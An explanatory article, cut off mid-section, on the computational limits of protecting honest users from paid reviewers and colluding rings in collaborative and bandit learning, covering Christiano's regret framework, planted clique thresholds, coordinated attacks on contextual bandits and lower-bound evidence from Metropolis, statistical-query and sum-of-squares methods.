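# Computational limits on identifying dishonest or coordinated contributors in collaborative learning

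## The learning problem, the honest users and the planted clique problem

Collaborative learning means training one decision-making system on reports pooled from many people. Online marketplaces, ride services and review sites all do this, and they can rarely check whether a given report is true. Suppose a marketplace uses buyers' ratings to learn which merchants to recommend, and one merchant pays a few hundred account holders for good ratings. The learning algorithm will start to recommend that merchant. This meets the algorithm's objective, which is to recommend merchants with good ratings, but the buyers who rate truthfully end up with worse goods.

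The example comes from *Manipulation-resistant online learning* (Christiano, 2017), a doctoral thesis at UC Berkeley. Platforms usually try to detect paid reviews from behavioural cues, such as the wording of a review or the age of an account. A determined manipulator can imitate those cues, so the platform and the manipulator keep adapting to each other, and the platform has no particular reason to expect to win. Christiano instead seeks guarantees that hold even when the manipulators are numerous, perfectly informed and perfectly coordinated.

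An algorithm that examined every possible grouping of the accounts might protect honest users very well, but it would take too long to run, because 300 accounts have more groupings than the observable universe has atoms. Computer scientists therefore ask what polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee. The number of steps in such an algorithm grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of users. In the literature on this problem, "fast" means polynomial-time.

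### The model

Christiano's model has a set of users, a set of actions and a set of experts, which are policies such as "recommend the cheapest merchant with at least a hundred sales". Each round has one active user, whose identity the learner knows. Every expert proposes an action (or a probability distribution over actions), the learner picks one, and the active user reports a loss, a number that is high when the recommendation turned out badly. In the easier version of the problem, the learner also finds out the loss that every other action would have produced. In the harder version, called a bandit problem, it finds out only the loss of the action it picked.

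Some unknown set H of users reports truthfully. H is the honest set, and its members' losses are the ones that count. The yardstick is the best single expert for H, chosen in hindsight and followed in every round that belongs to a member of H. Regret is the gap between what the members of H actually lost and what they would have lost under that expert:

$$\text{Regret}(H)=\sum_{t\in R_H}L_t(a_t)\;-\;\min_{x}\sum_{t\in R_H}\sum_{a}p_{x,t}(a)\,L_t(a)$$

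Here R_H is the set of rounds in which a member of H is active, a_t is the action the learner took in round t, L_t(a) is the loss of action a in that round, and p_{x,t}(a) is the probability that expert x recommends a in round t.

Minimising the total loss of all users, the usual goal in learning theory, does not protect honest users here because dishonest users can distort the total. Suppose there are two experts and 1,000 rounds, 600 with honest buyers and 400 with paid reviewers. Expert A sends everyone to a sound merchant, and expert B sends everyone to the merchant who pays the reviewers. Honest buyers lose 0.2 a round under A and 0.6 under B, while the paid reviewers report a loss of 1 under A and 0 under B. The total reported loss is 520 for A and 360 for B, so a learner that minimises the total settles on B. The honest buyers then lose 360 instead of the 120 they would have lost under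 A, a regret of 240.

The learner cannot minimise the loss of H directly, because it does not know H. Christiano therefore requires the regret bound to hold at once for all 2^n subsets of the n users, which include the honest set H.

This demand does not define honesty, so H can equally be a set of people who happen to like the same things. In *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, Christiano (2014) pointed out that groups with incompatible tastes can coexist under such a guarantee, using an earlier model in which users meet in pairs and decide whether to deal with each other. The guarantee also covers the paid reviewers. This does little harm in the 2017 model because each round belongs to one user, so the learner can recommend to a paid reviewer whatever that reviewer claims to enjoy, provided it does not make the same recommendation to honest users.

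A smaller H may have a better benchmark, because one policy can suit a narrow group more closely than a broad one, but it has fewer members to share the work of learning. The learner does not have to choose between a narrow group and a broad one, because the bound applies to both at once.

The same demand also creates the first problem with computing time. A standard learning algorithm could handle every H by brute force, making one copy of each expert for each possible H and using that copy only in rounds that belong to a member of its H. Regret in such algorithms grows with the logarithm of the number of experts, and the logarithm of 2^n is proportional to n, so the method needs only a reasonable amount of data. But a naive implementation has to track 2^n copies of each expert. Christiano notes a known shortcut that avoids this by treating each user independently, but it ignores any information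 about which users are connected to which.

### Detection, recovery and protection

"Catching" a coordinated group can mean any of three tasks. Detection is deciding whether a hidden group exists. Recovery is identifying its members. Protection is keeping the honest users' regret low, which does not require the learner to identify anyone.

Solving the recovery problem also solves the other two. An algorithm that reliably returns the members of a hidden group also detects whether one exists, and a learner that knew H could discard every report from outside H and run a standard algorithm on the remainder. Protection can succeed even when recovery fails. If the paid reviewers have so far praised a good merchant, their reports look like everyone else's, so nobody can identify them, but their reports have done no harm. Christiano proves a guarantee of this type, that honest users do nearly as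 well as if they had excluded all the dishonest ones from the start, although the protocol never identifies which users are dishonest.

Detection alone is less useful to a platform, because knowing that some ring exists among 10,000 accounts doesn't justify closing any particular one. Even full recovery doesn't prove dishonesty. Accounts that always agree may belong to a paid ring or to people with the same taste in films, and a record of who agrees with whom doesn't distinguish the two.

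### Agreement graphs and planted cliques

Most of what theorists know about the difficulty of finding hidden groups concerns the planted clique problem. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, joining some pairs of them. A clique is a set of vertices in which every pair is joined by an edge. In a random graph on n vertices, a fair coin toss for each pair decides whether it has an edge. Planting a clique means choosing k of the vertices at random and drawing every missing edge among them. The problem is to tell a graph with a planted clique from a purely random one (detection) or to find the k vertices (recovery).

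Reports from users can be turned into a graph of this kind. Suppose each pair of reviewers has rated one product in common, thumbs up or thumbs down, and an edge joins the two if their ratings match. Reviewers with independent, evenly divided opinions match half the time. Members of a ring who all rate from the same script match every time, so the ring is a planted clique. Each pair needs its own product because if everyone rated the same one, the graph would split into two blocks, those who liked it and those who did not, and the matches would no longer be independent.

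The hidden clique may also be the honest users. Suppose every pair of traders deals once, and an edge joins two traders if their deal went well. If deals between honest traders always go well and every other deal has an even chance of going well, the clique is H. The honest traders are easy to find when they make up at least half of the community. In a community of 10,000 with 5,000 honest traders, each honest trader would have about 7,500 good deals, and each of the others about 5,000. Finding the clique is difficult when it is a small part of a large community, whether its members are honest traders or a colluding ring.

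Real outsiders do not behave randomly, and a real ring can adapt. The random model is still useful because it is simple, and because a problem that is hard even when the rest of the data is random noise is no easier when an adversary can choose that data freely.

### A ring of 50 among 10,000 users

Take n = 10,000 users and a ring of k = 50 whose members always agree. Cliques also arise by chance, so the ring must be larger than those to stand out. The expected number of chance cliques with r members is the number of ways to choose r users, multiplied by 2 to the power −r(r−1)/2, the probability that all their pairs agree. This is about 12 for r = 21 and about 1/400 for r = 22, so the largest chance clique will have about 21 members. The usual formula, 2 log₂ n, gives 27, but it is accurate only for much larger n. For r = 50, the expected number is around 10^−233. Anyone who could check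 every set of 50 users would therefore find the ring and could be sure it had not arisen by chance.

The statistical threshold is the size above which unlimited computing time is enough to find a group, and the ring is far above it. The computational threshold is the size above which a known polynomial-time algorithm finds the group. Trying the obvious fast tests on the ring helps show why the two differ.

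The simplest test counts each user's edges, a number known as the degree. An ordinary user agrees with about 5,000 others, with a standard deviation of 50. A ring member agrees with all 49 other members, where chance would have given about 25, so membership raises the degree by about 25, or half a standard deviation. About 3,100 ordinary users will have a higher degree than the typical ring member, and the highest degree among them will be nearly 200 above the average. Ring members could also cancel the rise entirely by each disagreeing with 25 extra outsiders.

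One can test whether a ring exists, without identifying its members, by counting the edges in the whole graph. The ring adds about 610 edges to a total of 25 million, which has a standard deviation of about 3,500. A test based on this count would flag a graph with a ring only about 7 percentage points more often than a graph without one.

A better test uses all the edges together. It represents the graph as a matrix M with one row and one column per user, where an entry is +1/2 if the two users agree and −1/2 if they do not, and computes the largest eigenvalue of M. This is the highest value of xᵀMx over all vectors x of length one, where x assigns a weight to each user. Spreading the weight equally over the ring gives (k−1)/2, or about 25. But when the entries are random coin tosses, some choice of weights gives about √n, which is 100, so the ring's 25 is too small for this test to detect.

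The ring's signal can become visible before it reaches 100, because the noise adds to it. Let s = k/2 be the ring's own signal. Random matrix theory gives a combined eigenvalue of about s + n/(4s) once s exceeds √n/2. With 10,000 users, that threshold is s = 50, or k = 100.

| Ring size among 10,000 users | Rise in a member's degree (standard deviation 50) | Extra edges in the graph (standard deviation about 3,500) | Largest eigenvalue (about 100 with no ring) |
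|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 610 | 100, ring invisible |
| 100 | 50 | 2,500 | 100, borderline |
| 200 | 100 | 10,000 | 125 |
| 400 | 200 | 40,000 | 213 |

All of these tests start to work when the ring's size k is around √n, and for the same reason. A user's degree is a sum of n coin tosses, which fluctuates by an amount proportional to √n, while a ring adds an amount proportional to k. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) gives the exact thresholds. Identifying members by degree requires a clique of order √(n log n). The extra logarithm is needed because members' degrees must exceed the highest degree among n outsiders. The largest eigenvalue detects a clique once its size reaches √n.

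### Cleverer algorithms and exhaustive search

With 10,000 users, a ring of 50 is 0.5√n, which is too small for the simple tests to detect. A message-passing algorithm by Deshpande and Montanari, in which neighbouring vertices repeatedly update their estimates of who belongs to the clique, recovers cliques down to about 0.61√n, or 61 members. An algorithm by Kunisky and Mao recovers cliques down to 0.332√n, or 33 members, in roughly the time it takes to multiply two n-by-n matrices. The ring is above this second limit, so finding it should be computationally feasible, although both limits are for very large n and don't guarantee success on a graph of this size.

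An older trick uses more computing time to find smaller cliques. It guesses two members of the ring and keeps only the users who agree with both. All the other members remain, since they agree with everyone in the ring, while each outsider remains with probability 1/4. This leaves 48 members among about 2,500 outsiders. The square root of 2,500 is 50, so the ring has grown from half the critical size to almost exactly the critical size. Four correct guesses leave 46 members among about 625 outsiders, and 46 is nearly twice the square root of 625. The guessing takes the extra time, because a random pair of users lies inside the ring only about once in 41,000 tries, and a random group of four about once in 1.8 billion.

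When k is any fixed fraction of √n, a fixed number of guesses is enough and the running time stays polynomial, though the exponent rises as the fraction falls. Once k grows more slowly than √n, the number of guesses must grow with n, and the running time is no longer polynomial.

Extended fully, the same idea gives an exhaustive search that works for any clique above the statistical threshold. The search lists every set of roughly 2 log₂ n users, or a few more, keeps the sets whose members all agree, and for each one collects the users who agree with everybody in it. When the starting set lies inside the ring, hardly any outsider agrees with all its members by chance, so the collected users are almost entirely the rest of the ring. The search doesn't need to list the sets of 50, because a starting set slightly larger than any clique that arises by chance is enough to identify the ring.

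The number of seeds is about n raised to a multiple of log n, so trying them all takes what is called quasi-polynomial time. This is far less than the 2^n steps needed to try every subset, but it grows faster than any fixed power of n because the exponent also grows with n. With 10,000 users, there are about 10^67 sets of 22. If a search takes n^(log₂ n) steps, doubling the number of users multiplies the work by 2n², which is 200 million when n is 10,000. The same doubling would only quadruple the work of an algorithm that takes n² steps.

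The theory describes how the problem changes as the platform grows. If the ring stays at 50 members while the platform grows to a million users, the largest chance clique has about 33 members, so the ring is still statistically unmistakable. But √n is now 1,000, so the ring is a twentieth of the critical size, and a member's degree rises by the same 25 against a standard deviation of 500. Boosting the message-passing algorithm far enough would require guessing eight members correctly, and eight users chosen at random all belong to the ring about once in 5 × 10^34 draws.

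Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding planted cliques much smaller than √n, and the planted clique conjecture is that none exists. In the form that Kunisky and Mao describe as widely believed, no polynomial-time algorithm can detect or recover a clique of size at most n^(1/2−ε), for any fixed ε > 0. The evidence for the conjecture is indirect, largely proofs that particular families of algorithms fail.

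*Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) bases public-key encryption on a stronger version of the planted clique conjecture. It assumes that even if an attacker can take n to the power of a constant times (log n)^α steps, for some α strictly between 0 and 1, the attacker's probability of answering "clique" differs by at most one third between graphs with and without a planted clique. This number of steps is larger than any polynomial but smaller than exhaustive search requires, which corresponds to α = 1 and would break the scheme.

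*Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent* (Hirahara and Shimizu, 2024) proves that most versions of the conjecture are equivalent, including versions about finding the clique and versions about deciding whether there is one. Although detection looks easier than recovery, this leaves little hope for a fast detector where fast recovery is impossible. The theorem does not extend to protection, and linking hidden cliques to the regret of honest users requires a separate argument.

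### Imperfect agreement, reductions and conditional lower bounds

Members of real rings do not always agree, because some are careless and others occasionally disagree on purpose. The corresponding graph problem is the planted dense subgraph problem, in which each pair of vertices in a hidden set of k vertices has an edge with probability p, which is higher than the background rate q but below 1. Setting p = 1 and q = 1/2 gives the planted clique problem.

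Disagreement within the ring weakens the fast tests in proportion. If the 50 members agree with each other 90 per cent of the time, a member's degree rises by about 20 instead of 25. An unlimited search could still find the ring even if the fast tests failed, because the expected number of groups of 50 that agree this much by chance is still below 10^−60. At 75 per cent agreement, the rise is 12, and more than 10^60 groups of 50 users would agree that often by chance. Even an unlimited search for dense groups would then not single out the ring, which may be impossible to find by any method.

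Some hidden patterns have no such gap. *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (2026) contrasts cliques and dense subgraphs, for which the gap appears central, with certain hidden trees and paths that fast algorithms can recover all the way down to the statistical threshold. The difficulty therefore arises for groups whose members are all connected to one another, and a ring of colluders looks like such a group.

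Theorists show that a learning task is as hard as planted clique by using a reduction, a fast procedure that turns any instance of one problem into an instance of another so that solving the second solves the first. Here, the reduction turns planted clique into the learning task. A fast algorithm for the task would then find planted cliques, so if no fast algorithm can find them, none can perform the task. This gives a conditional lower bound, which is a proof that no fast algorithm does better than a stated level if the hardness assumption is true. Kunisky and Mao list several statistical problems that researchers have tied to planted clique in this way, including detecting dense subgraphs and unusual blocks in a matrix of noisy numbers. Achieving low regret for honest users is also tied to planted clique, because a learner with low enough regret would reveal a hidden clique.

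A conditional lower bound shows that a problem is hard only if its underlying assumption is true. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of its AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that computers can solve certain problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. Hundreds of studies rely on the hypothesis, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), and the two computer scientists who first proposed it are helping to organise an independent review of the announcements. If the disproof stands, the reductions in those studies will still be correct, but they will no longer establish that any problem is hard. Planted clique is a separate assumption about random graphs, whereas the exponential time hypothesis concerns the worst cases of a logic problem, so disproving the hypothesis would not by itself provide a fast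 way to find a clique.

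## What no algorithm can achieve, whatever its computing time

A learner with unlimited computing time would detect any ring above the statistical threshold, but honest users would still incur some regret while it gathered the reports it needed. That regret comes from a lack of information, so only regret beyond it can result from limited computation.

### A lower bound from coin tosses

The simplest proof is in Christiano's thesis. One buyer deals with N merchants in rotation for T rounds, so each merchant gets T/N rounds. In each round the learner decides whether the deal goes ahead. If it does, a fair coin decides whether the buyer gains 1 or loses 1. If it doesn't, the buyer gets 0. Every round has an expected value of zero either way, so the buyer's expected total is zero whatever the learner does.

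In this model H can include merchants as well as buyers, and the benchmark is what the buyer would have gained by dealing only with the merchants in H. After the last round, let H consist of the buyer and every merchant whose tosses happened to favour the buyer overall. The sum of k fair tosses ends up about 0.8√k away from zero on average, and about half of the merchants finish on the favourable side. The learner's expected gain is zero, so the regret is the whole of the benchmark:

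$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(H)]\;\approx\;\frac{N}{2}\cdot 0.8\sqrt{\frac{T}{N}}\;=\;0.4\sqrt{NT}$$

If a buyer makes 100 deals with each of 10,000 merchants, T is a million. The 5,000 lucky merchants would have brought the buyer about 8 each, or 40,000 in total.

A single buyer who takes part in every round is a special case, though Christiano argues that it should be the easiest one for the learner. Christiano's 2014 paper on reputation systems proves a bound of the same order for a community where users meet in random pairs. The proof constructs a group H. Half of the users are placed in H automatically, and each of the others joins only if their dealings with existing members came out positive. About a quarter of all users join this way, each adding a surplus of order √(T/N), for a total of order √(NT). The users left out form a second group, whose benchmark is zero on average. The learner's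 total over both groups is also zero on average, so the learner must fall short by order √(NT) for at least one of them.

We can choose H after the tosses, even though nobody in the example is really dishonest, because the guarantee has to hold for every H. A bound of the same order applies even if H is fixed in advance. Suppose half of the merchants are worth 0.1 a deal to the buyer on average, and the other half lose the buyer 0.1. Over 100 deals, a good merchant's total averages +10 and a bad one's −10, each with a standard deviation of about 10. The learner will keep mistaking some good merchants for bad ones and some bad for good throughout the 100 deals, so the buyer loses a few units per merchant.

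### The cost of each dishonest user

If k = T/N is the number of interactions per user, √(NT) equals N√k. Christiano interprets this to mean that, for each dishonest user, honest users must collectively lose an amount of order √k over the first k interactions to get enough information to identify that user statistically. In the example with 10,000 merchants, a buyer who accepts every deal loses about 8 to each of the 5,000 merchants outside H. A buyer who refuses every deal avoids this loss but gives up the same amount in gains from the merchants inside H.

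The unavoidable loss grows more slowly than the number of interactions. It is about 8 over 100 interactions and about 80 over 10,000, so the average loss per interaction falls from 0.08 to 0.008. The loss is largest on a newcomer's first interaction, because the learner has no evidence about them. A manipulator can therefore do more damage by spreading the same activity over more accounts. The unavoidable loss from 10,000 interactions is about 80 if they all go through one account, but about 800 if they are split evenly across 100 accounts.

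Subtle cheating is also more damaging than blatant cheating. A merchant who cheats the buyer every time will stand out within about ten deals, after doing about 10 units of harm. A merchant whose deals cost the buyer 0.01 units on average does 100 units of harm over 10,000 deals, and their record is still only one standard deviation worse than a neutral merchant's.

The coin-toss argument also applies to the expert model. Suppose there are two experts, and a coin toss in each round decides which one gains 1 and which loses 1. The users fall into two groups, according to which expert happened to serve them better. The learner's expected total is zero, while the two groups' benchmarks add up to a gain of about 0.8√(NT), so at least one group has an expected regret of 0.4√(NT) or more. When there are many users, this lower bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor, because *Collaborative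 Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016) gives a fast algorithm with regret of order √(T(N + log M)) for M experts.

The loss per member is somewhat higher in small groups. If the users form 1/α independent clusters, each containing a fraction α of the community, a user has to learn which cluster they belong to. Christiano notes that this adds about √(k log(1/α)) to the user's loss over k decisions, even if the learner already knows everyone else's cluster.

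### When the learner sees only the loss of the action it picked

Christiano proves that when a bandit problem has many actions, called arms, seeing only the chosen arm's loss can make pooling reports almost useless.

The proof has N users and A arms, and each user takes part in A/2 rounds, so there are T = NA/2 rounds in total. For each pair of a user and an arm, a coin toss decides whether the loss is 0 or 1 the first time the learner picks that arm for that user. The loss is 1 every time after that. (The thesis gives the loss for a repeat as 0 in its definition, but the rest of the proof requires 1.) An untried arm has an expected loss of 1/2 and a repeated arm has a loss of 1, so the learner's expected loss is at least 1/2 in every round.

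The learner makes NA/2 picks among A arms, so it picks some arm for at most half of the users. About half of the users who never received that arm had a coin toss that made it free, and this group, H, is about a quarter of the community. Since no one in H ever tried the arm, it would have cost them 0 in every round, so the benchmark for H is zero. The learner's loss on H is proportional to T.

With 10,000 users and 100 merchants, each user makes 50 purchases, for a total of 500,000 rounds. The members of H, about 2,500 users, lose about 25 each, or about 62,500 in total, although all of them would have lost nothing by always buying from one particular merchant.

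The benchmark is less attainable than it sounds, because regret is measured on the losses offered in each round. If the learner had picked the zero-loss arm for a member of H, that arm would have had a loss of 1 from then on. The theorem therefore concerns environments that react to the learner, such as a market in which merchants treat new customers well and exploit returning ones.

Sharing fails because the learner can't tell whose reports are relevant to whom. If every purchase revealed how all 100 merchants would have treated the buyer, the learner could see from a member's own purchases that the free merchant suited them. With bandit feedback, information about a merchant that a user hasn't tried has to come from other users. Their reports help only if their experience resembles that user's, and in the proof the coin tosses for different users are independent. The members of H agree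 about one merchant, but none of them has tried it, so the data don't show their agreement.

Each user then has to explore the arms more or less alone. Christiano predicted in 2016 that, without statistical assumptions, regret in the bandit problem would be at least of order √(TAN), which is already proportional to T when T = NA/2. The obstacle depends on the number of actions, not on the number of policies for choosing among them. If the only choice is whether to recommend a purchase, A is 2 and the theorem covers one round per user. Users can then still learn from other people's reports, even with a very large set of candidate policies.

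### Coalitions that share the same expected payoffs

In *Competitive Collaborative Learning*, Awerbuch and Kleinberg (2005) obtained a much stronger guarantee for bandit problems by assuming more about the honest users. In their model, a constant fraction of the users are honest and belong to coalitions. A product has the same expected quality for all members of a coalition who try it at the same time, but that quality may change over time. Dishonest users may behave in any way.

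The algorithm in *Competitive Collaborative Learning* reduces the average regret per honest user to an arbitrarily small constant in polylogarithmic time, so the number of steps grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. According to the abstract of a talk of the same title on this work, earlier methods needed linear time.

As Christiano describes the method, each user learns either a good arm or one other user to delegate their decisions to, and that user may delegate in turn. This works because an arm that is good for one member of a coalition is assumed to be good for all of them, so a user who finds one reliable fellow member doesn't need to try all the arms.

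Christiano's construction violates this assumption, because an arm can cost 0 for a user who has never tried it while costing 1 for another member of the same group who has. Awerbuch and Kleinberg's model allows an eBay seller to deliver promptly one month and late the next, but not to deliver promptly to some members of a coalition and late to others at the same time. Christiano considers the assumption strong and likely to fail if some sellers are adversarial. His algorithm has weaker bounds than Awerbuch and Kleinberg's on the same bandit problem, and his lower bound shows that their guarantee is impossible without statistical assumptions.

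### Coordinated attacks when the best choice depends on context

Even if all honest users have identical tastes, a minority of colluders can greatly reduce the value of pooling data when the best recommendation depends on context. In *Coordinated Attacks against Contextual Bandits*, Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2022) studied a recommendation system with L users, S contexts (such as search keywords or browsing histories) and A actions. The honest ("good") users all have the same average reward for each action in each context. A fraction α of users are adversarial. They can see the system's whole history, coordinate, and report any context and any reward.

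The learner receives a fixed identifier for each user but no label showing who is good. It has to find a policy whose average reward for good users is within ε of the best possible, using as few interactions per user as it can. All users take part about equally often, and ε is smaller than α, because otherwise the learner could ignore the adversaries.

The table gives the number of interactions each user needs when all contexts are equally common, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. The example has 100 contexts, 100 actions, an error of 0.01 and a million users, 10 per cent of whom are adversaries.

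| Situation | Interactions per user | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Each user learns alone | SA/ε² | 100,000,000 |
| Everyone is good and the learner pools all data | SA/(Lε²) | 100 |
| Some users are adversarial: algorithm of Kwon and colleagues | min(S, A)·α/ε² | 100,000 |
| Some users are adversarial: lower bound for any algorithm | min(S, A)·α²/ε² | 10,000 |

In this example, a 10 per cent minority of adversaries raises the number of interactions needed per user at least a hundredfold. Pooling is still much better than learning alone, but recruiting more users no longer helps. In a simulation with 20 contexts and 10 actions, Kwon and colleagues found that adding users improved the learned policy only up to a threshold of order SA/α users, after which only more data from each user improved it.

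The proof of the lower bound compares two worlds. In one, every reward is a fair coin toss, so there is nothing to learn. In the other, each context has a secretly chosen best action, which pays good users with probability 1/2 + ε, while every other action pays with probability 1/2. The adversaries know the best action and choose their rewards for it so that the whole population's rewards look like fair coin tosses.

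They can do this as long as the learner has played the best action with each user fewer than about α²/ε² times. If ε = 0.01 and α = 0.1, a good user averages 51 successes after 100 plays. The adversaries can bring the average over all users back to 50 by averaging 41 themselves, which is less than two standard deviations below a fair coin's mean. After 10,000 plays they would have to average 4,100 successes, and a fair coin almost never gives fewer than 4,800. In the full proof, the adversaries have to match the whole distribution of results, not just the average, which lowers the limit on plays by a constant and a logarithmic factor.

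The learner cannot tell the two worlds apart until it passes this number of plays. An algorithm that reliably found the best actions with fewer plays would let the learner tell them apart, so no such algorithm exists.

The factor min(S, A) arises because the learner doesn't know which action to repeat. If there are many more contexts than actions, it rarely sees the same context twice with the same user, so it has to guess and plays the best action only about once in A interactions. If there are many more actions than contexts, it finds the best action for only a few of a user's contexts, and each of those contexts comes up once in S interactions.

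The bound assumes that the number of users is at most polynomial in S, A and 1/ε. With more than A^S users, the learner could assign a separate group of users to test each possible policy, and about 1/ε² interactions per user would be enough. For 100 contexts and 100 actions, this would take 10^200 users.

The lower bound and the algorithm's performance still differ by a factor of α (a factor of 10 in the example). Kwon and colleagues attribute this gap to different assumptions about the rewards. Their lower bound uses rewards of 0 or 1, while their algorithm uses robust averaging methods that assume only bounded variance. Better averaging methods for rewards that rarely take extreme values might close the gap.

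### What user identities add

The algorithm of Kwon and colleagues protects good users without identifying them, but it requires a record of which reports came from the same user. Many other bandit algorithms do not use this information and instead assume a limit on total corruption. That assumption fails if a fixed fraction of users lie in every round, because total corruption then grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In an experiment with 500 users and 500 interactions per user, a small fraction of adversaries easily defeated an algorithm of this type, while the algorithm that used identities remained robust. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) reviews earlier work on corrupted bandits and notes that those algorithms serve a single user and do not try to detect corrupted users among many.

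*Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) gives an algorithm for a network of agents that learn from their neighbours in a bandit problem without contexts. If the adversary corrupts at most a preset fraction of an agent's neighbours, the agent's regret does not depend on the total amount of corruption. Above that fraction, the regret bound gains a term that depends on this total. The algorithm remains usable because it never permanently rules out an arm based on data that might be corrupted.

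## The evidence that small planted cliques are hard to find

Nobody has proved that finding planted cliques much smaller than √n takes more than polynomial time. Such a proof would also show that P and NP differ, because if they were equal, a fast algorithm could find the largest clique in any graph. Assuming that P and NP differ is probably not enough to prove that planted clique is hard. That assumption concerns the hardest graphs, while planted clique concerns typical ones, and Barak, Hopkins and colleagues (2016), in *A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem*, consider it unlikely that anyone can derive the problem's hardness from assumptions of this kind.

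Theorists have proved that particular families of algorithms fail to find planted cliques smaller than √n. Such a proof is informative only if the same family can find larger cliques, because otherwise its failure on small ones has nothing to do with √n.

### Jerrum's Markov chain

Jerrum introduced the planted clique problem in 1992 to study the Metropolis process, a random search that grows and shrinks a clique one vertex at a time. Each step picks a vertex at random. If the vertex is outside the clique and has an edge to every member, the process adds it. If the vertex is in the clique, the process removes it with probability e^(−β), where a larger β favours larger cliques. Otherwise the clique stays the same.

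Jerrum proved that for a planted clique of n^α vertices, with any α below 1/2, there is a starting clique from which the Metropolis process needs more than polynomial time to reach even (1+ε) log₂ n vertices. The process stalls because a ring member is no more likely than anyone else to fit a clique made of outsiders. With 10,000 users and a ring of 50, a clique that the process has grown to 13 members will usually include nobody from the ring, and only about one more outsider will fit it.

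Jerrum did not show that the process succeeds above √n, and Chen, Mossel and Zadik (2022) proved in *Almost-Linear Planted Cliques Elude the Metropolis Process* that, from a bad start, it fails for every α below 1. This includes sizes at which counting each user's edges is enough to find the clique. The process also fails from the empty clique, the natural place to start, except possibly when β is of the same order as log n, a case that their proofs leave open. Jerrum had written that failure above √n would be "a severe indictment of the Metropolis process", yet many later papers cited his 1992 theorem as the first evidence for the planted clique conjecture. The theorem is weak evidence because other local searches do better. Kunisky and Mao cite a variant of the process that finds cliques of some constant multiple of √n.

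### Algorithms that use only averages

A much broader family of algorithms uses data only through averages. These algorithms submit statistical queries, such as "what fraction of accounts praised both product 3 and product 17?", and receive each answer to within a stated error. The family includes gradient descent, simulated annealing, principal component analysis, k-means clustering and most other standard methods.

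*Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques* (Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues, 2012) proves a bound for this family on a two-sided version of the problem. Suppose 10,000 accounts each rate 10,000 products. About 50 accounts form a ring that praises the same 50 products, and every other rating is a coin toss. In general, n accounts rate n products, and the ring's ratings form a hidden k-by-k block.

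On average, 50 per cent of accounts praise an ordinary product, and 50.25 per cent praise a product on the ring's list. An average over 10,000 accounts has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, so the ring's effect is half a standard deviation. The effect would equal the standard deviation in an average over n²/k² accounts, which is 40,000 here. Only n accounts are available, so the effect is that large only if k is at least √n.

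Feldman and colleagues proved that no set of questions does much better than the simplest strategy, asking about one product at a time. If k is at most n^(1/2−δ), for a fixed δ > 0, a statistical algorithm needs at least n^(c log n) queries for some constant c. This holds even if every answer is as accurate as an average over n^(1+δ) accounts, which is more than the actual number of accounts.

Exhaustive search matches this bound. It can go through every set of log₂ n products and compute the fraction of accounts that praised them all. That fraction is at least k/n if the whole set is on the ring's list, and about half that otherwise.

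Rings whose members agree imperfectly are even harder for these algorithms to find. Suppose k is n^(1/3) and ring members praise the listed products with a probability only n^(−1/4) above one half. These algorithms then need at least n^(c·n^(1/3)) queries, for some constant c > 0, although an unlimited search would still find the ring.

This evidence is stronger than Jerrum's because statistical algorithms succeed once k is a few times √n, by looking at each product's average. But the two-sided problem is at least as hard as ordinary planted clique, so a lower bound for the first doesn't automatically apply to the second. Feldman and colleagues expect the two to behave alike, since the known algorithms for one adapt easily to the other.

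The only algorithm they knew of that provably has no statistical counterpart is Gaussian elimination over a finite field, such as the integers modulo 2. Gaussian elimination solves linear equations by removing one unknown at a time.

### Sum-of-squares programs

A semidefinite program (SDP) is an optimisation over matrices with no negative eigenvalues, and computers can solve it efficiently. The sum-of-squares method produces a series of ever larger SDPs for the clique problem. At degree d, the program assigns each set of up to d vertices a number that stands in for the probability that the whole set belongs to the clique.

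These numbers must satisfy some of the rules for real probabilities. Any set containing two vertices with no edge between them gets 0. The numbers for single vertices add up to the size of the clique. The numbers also can't give a negative average for the square of any polynomial of degree at most d/2. Solving the program takes n^(O(d)) steps, so the running time is polynomial for any fixed degree d.

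A random graph on 10,000 vertices has no clique much larger than 21, so a perfect program would find no valid numbers for a clique of 50. Barak and colleagues proved that on large random graphs, valid numbers almost always exist for clique sizes up to

$$n^{1/2-c\sqrt{d/\log n}}$$

for some constant c. The program therefore can't certify that a random graph has no clique of this size, and its optimum doesn't distinguish random graphs from graphs with a planted one.

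In 2003 Feige and Krauthgamer proved a similar bound for a weaker series of SDPs. Sum of squares outperforms that series on several other problems, and until 2016 it remained possible that some fixed degree would find cliques of size n^ε for any ε > 0. Barak and colleagues then ruled this out for the natural algorithms based on the program's optimum.

To construct the numbers, Barak and colleagues imagined an observer with limited computing time. The graph determines whether vertex 17 is in the clique, but the observer can't work it out. A reasonable estimate of the probability that it is starts at k/n and rises if vertex 17 has many edges. For every quantity that is a simple enough polynomial in the edges, they required their numbers to match, on average over graphs, the values that hold when a clique really is planted.

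SDPs do find cliques of some constant multiple of √n, so this family also passes the test that the Metropolis process fails. But the bound has two gaps. First, it is formally about certifying that a graph has no clique, and nobody knows a reduction between that and finding one, although the proof also rules out some ways of using the program to search. Second, as Kunisky and Mao point out, the bound doesn't cover every size below √n. For example, a clique of √n/log n vertices grows more slowly than √n but is still larger than the sizes the bound excludes at any fixed degree.

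Sum-of-squares programs also fail on a problem that Gaussian elimination solves quickly. In 2001 Grigoriev proved that they can't detect contradictions in random systems of equations modulo 2 with three unknowns in each equation.

### Low-degree polynomials and the square root of n

The polynomial condition used by Barak and colleagues developed into a method of its own, which is now the most common source of evidence. It treats any test on a graph as a polynomial in the edges. As Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, explains, counting triangles is a polynomial of degree 3, because each triangle multiplies three edges together. The method measures how well the best polynomial f of degree at most D separates graphs with a planted clique from random ones:

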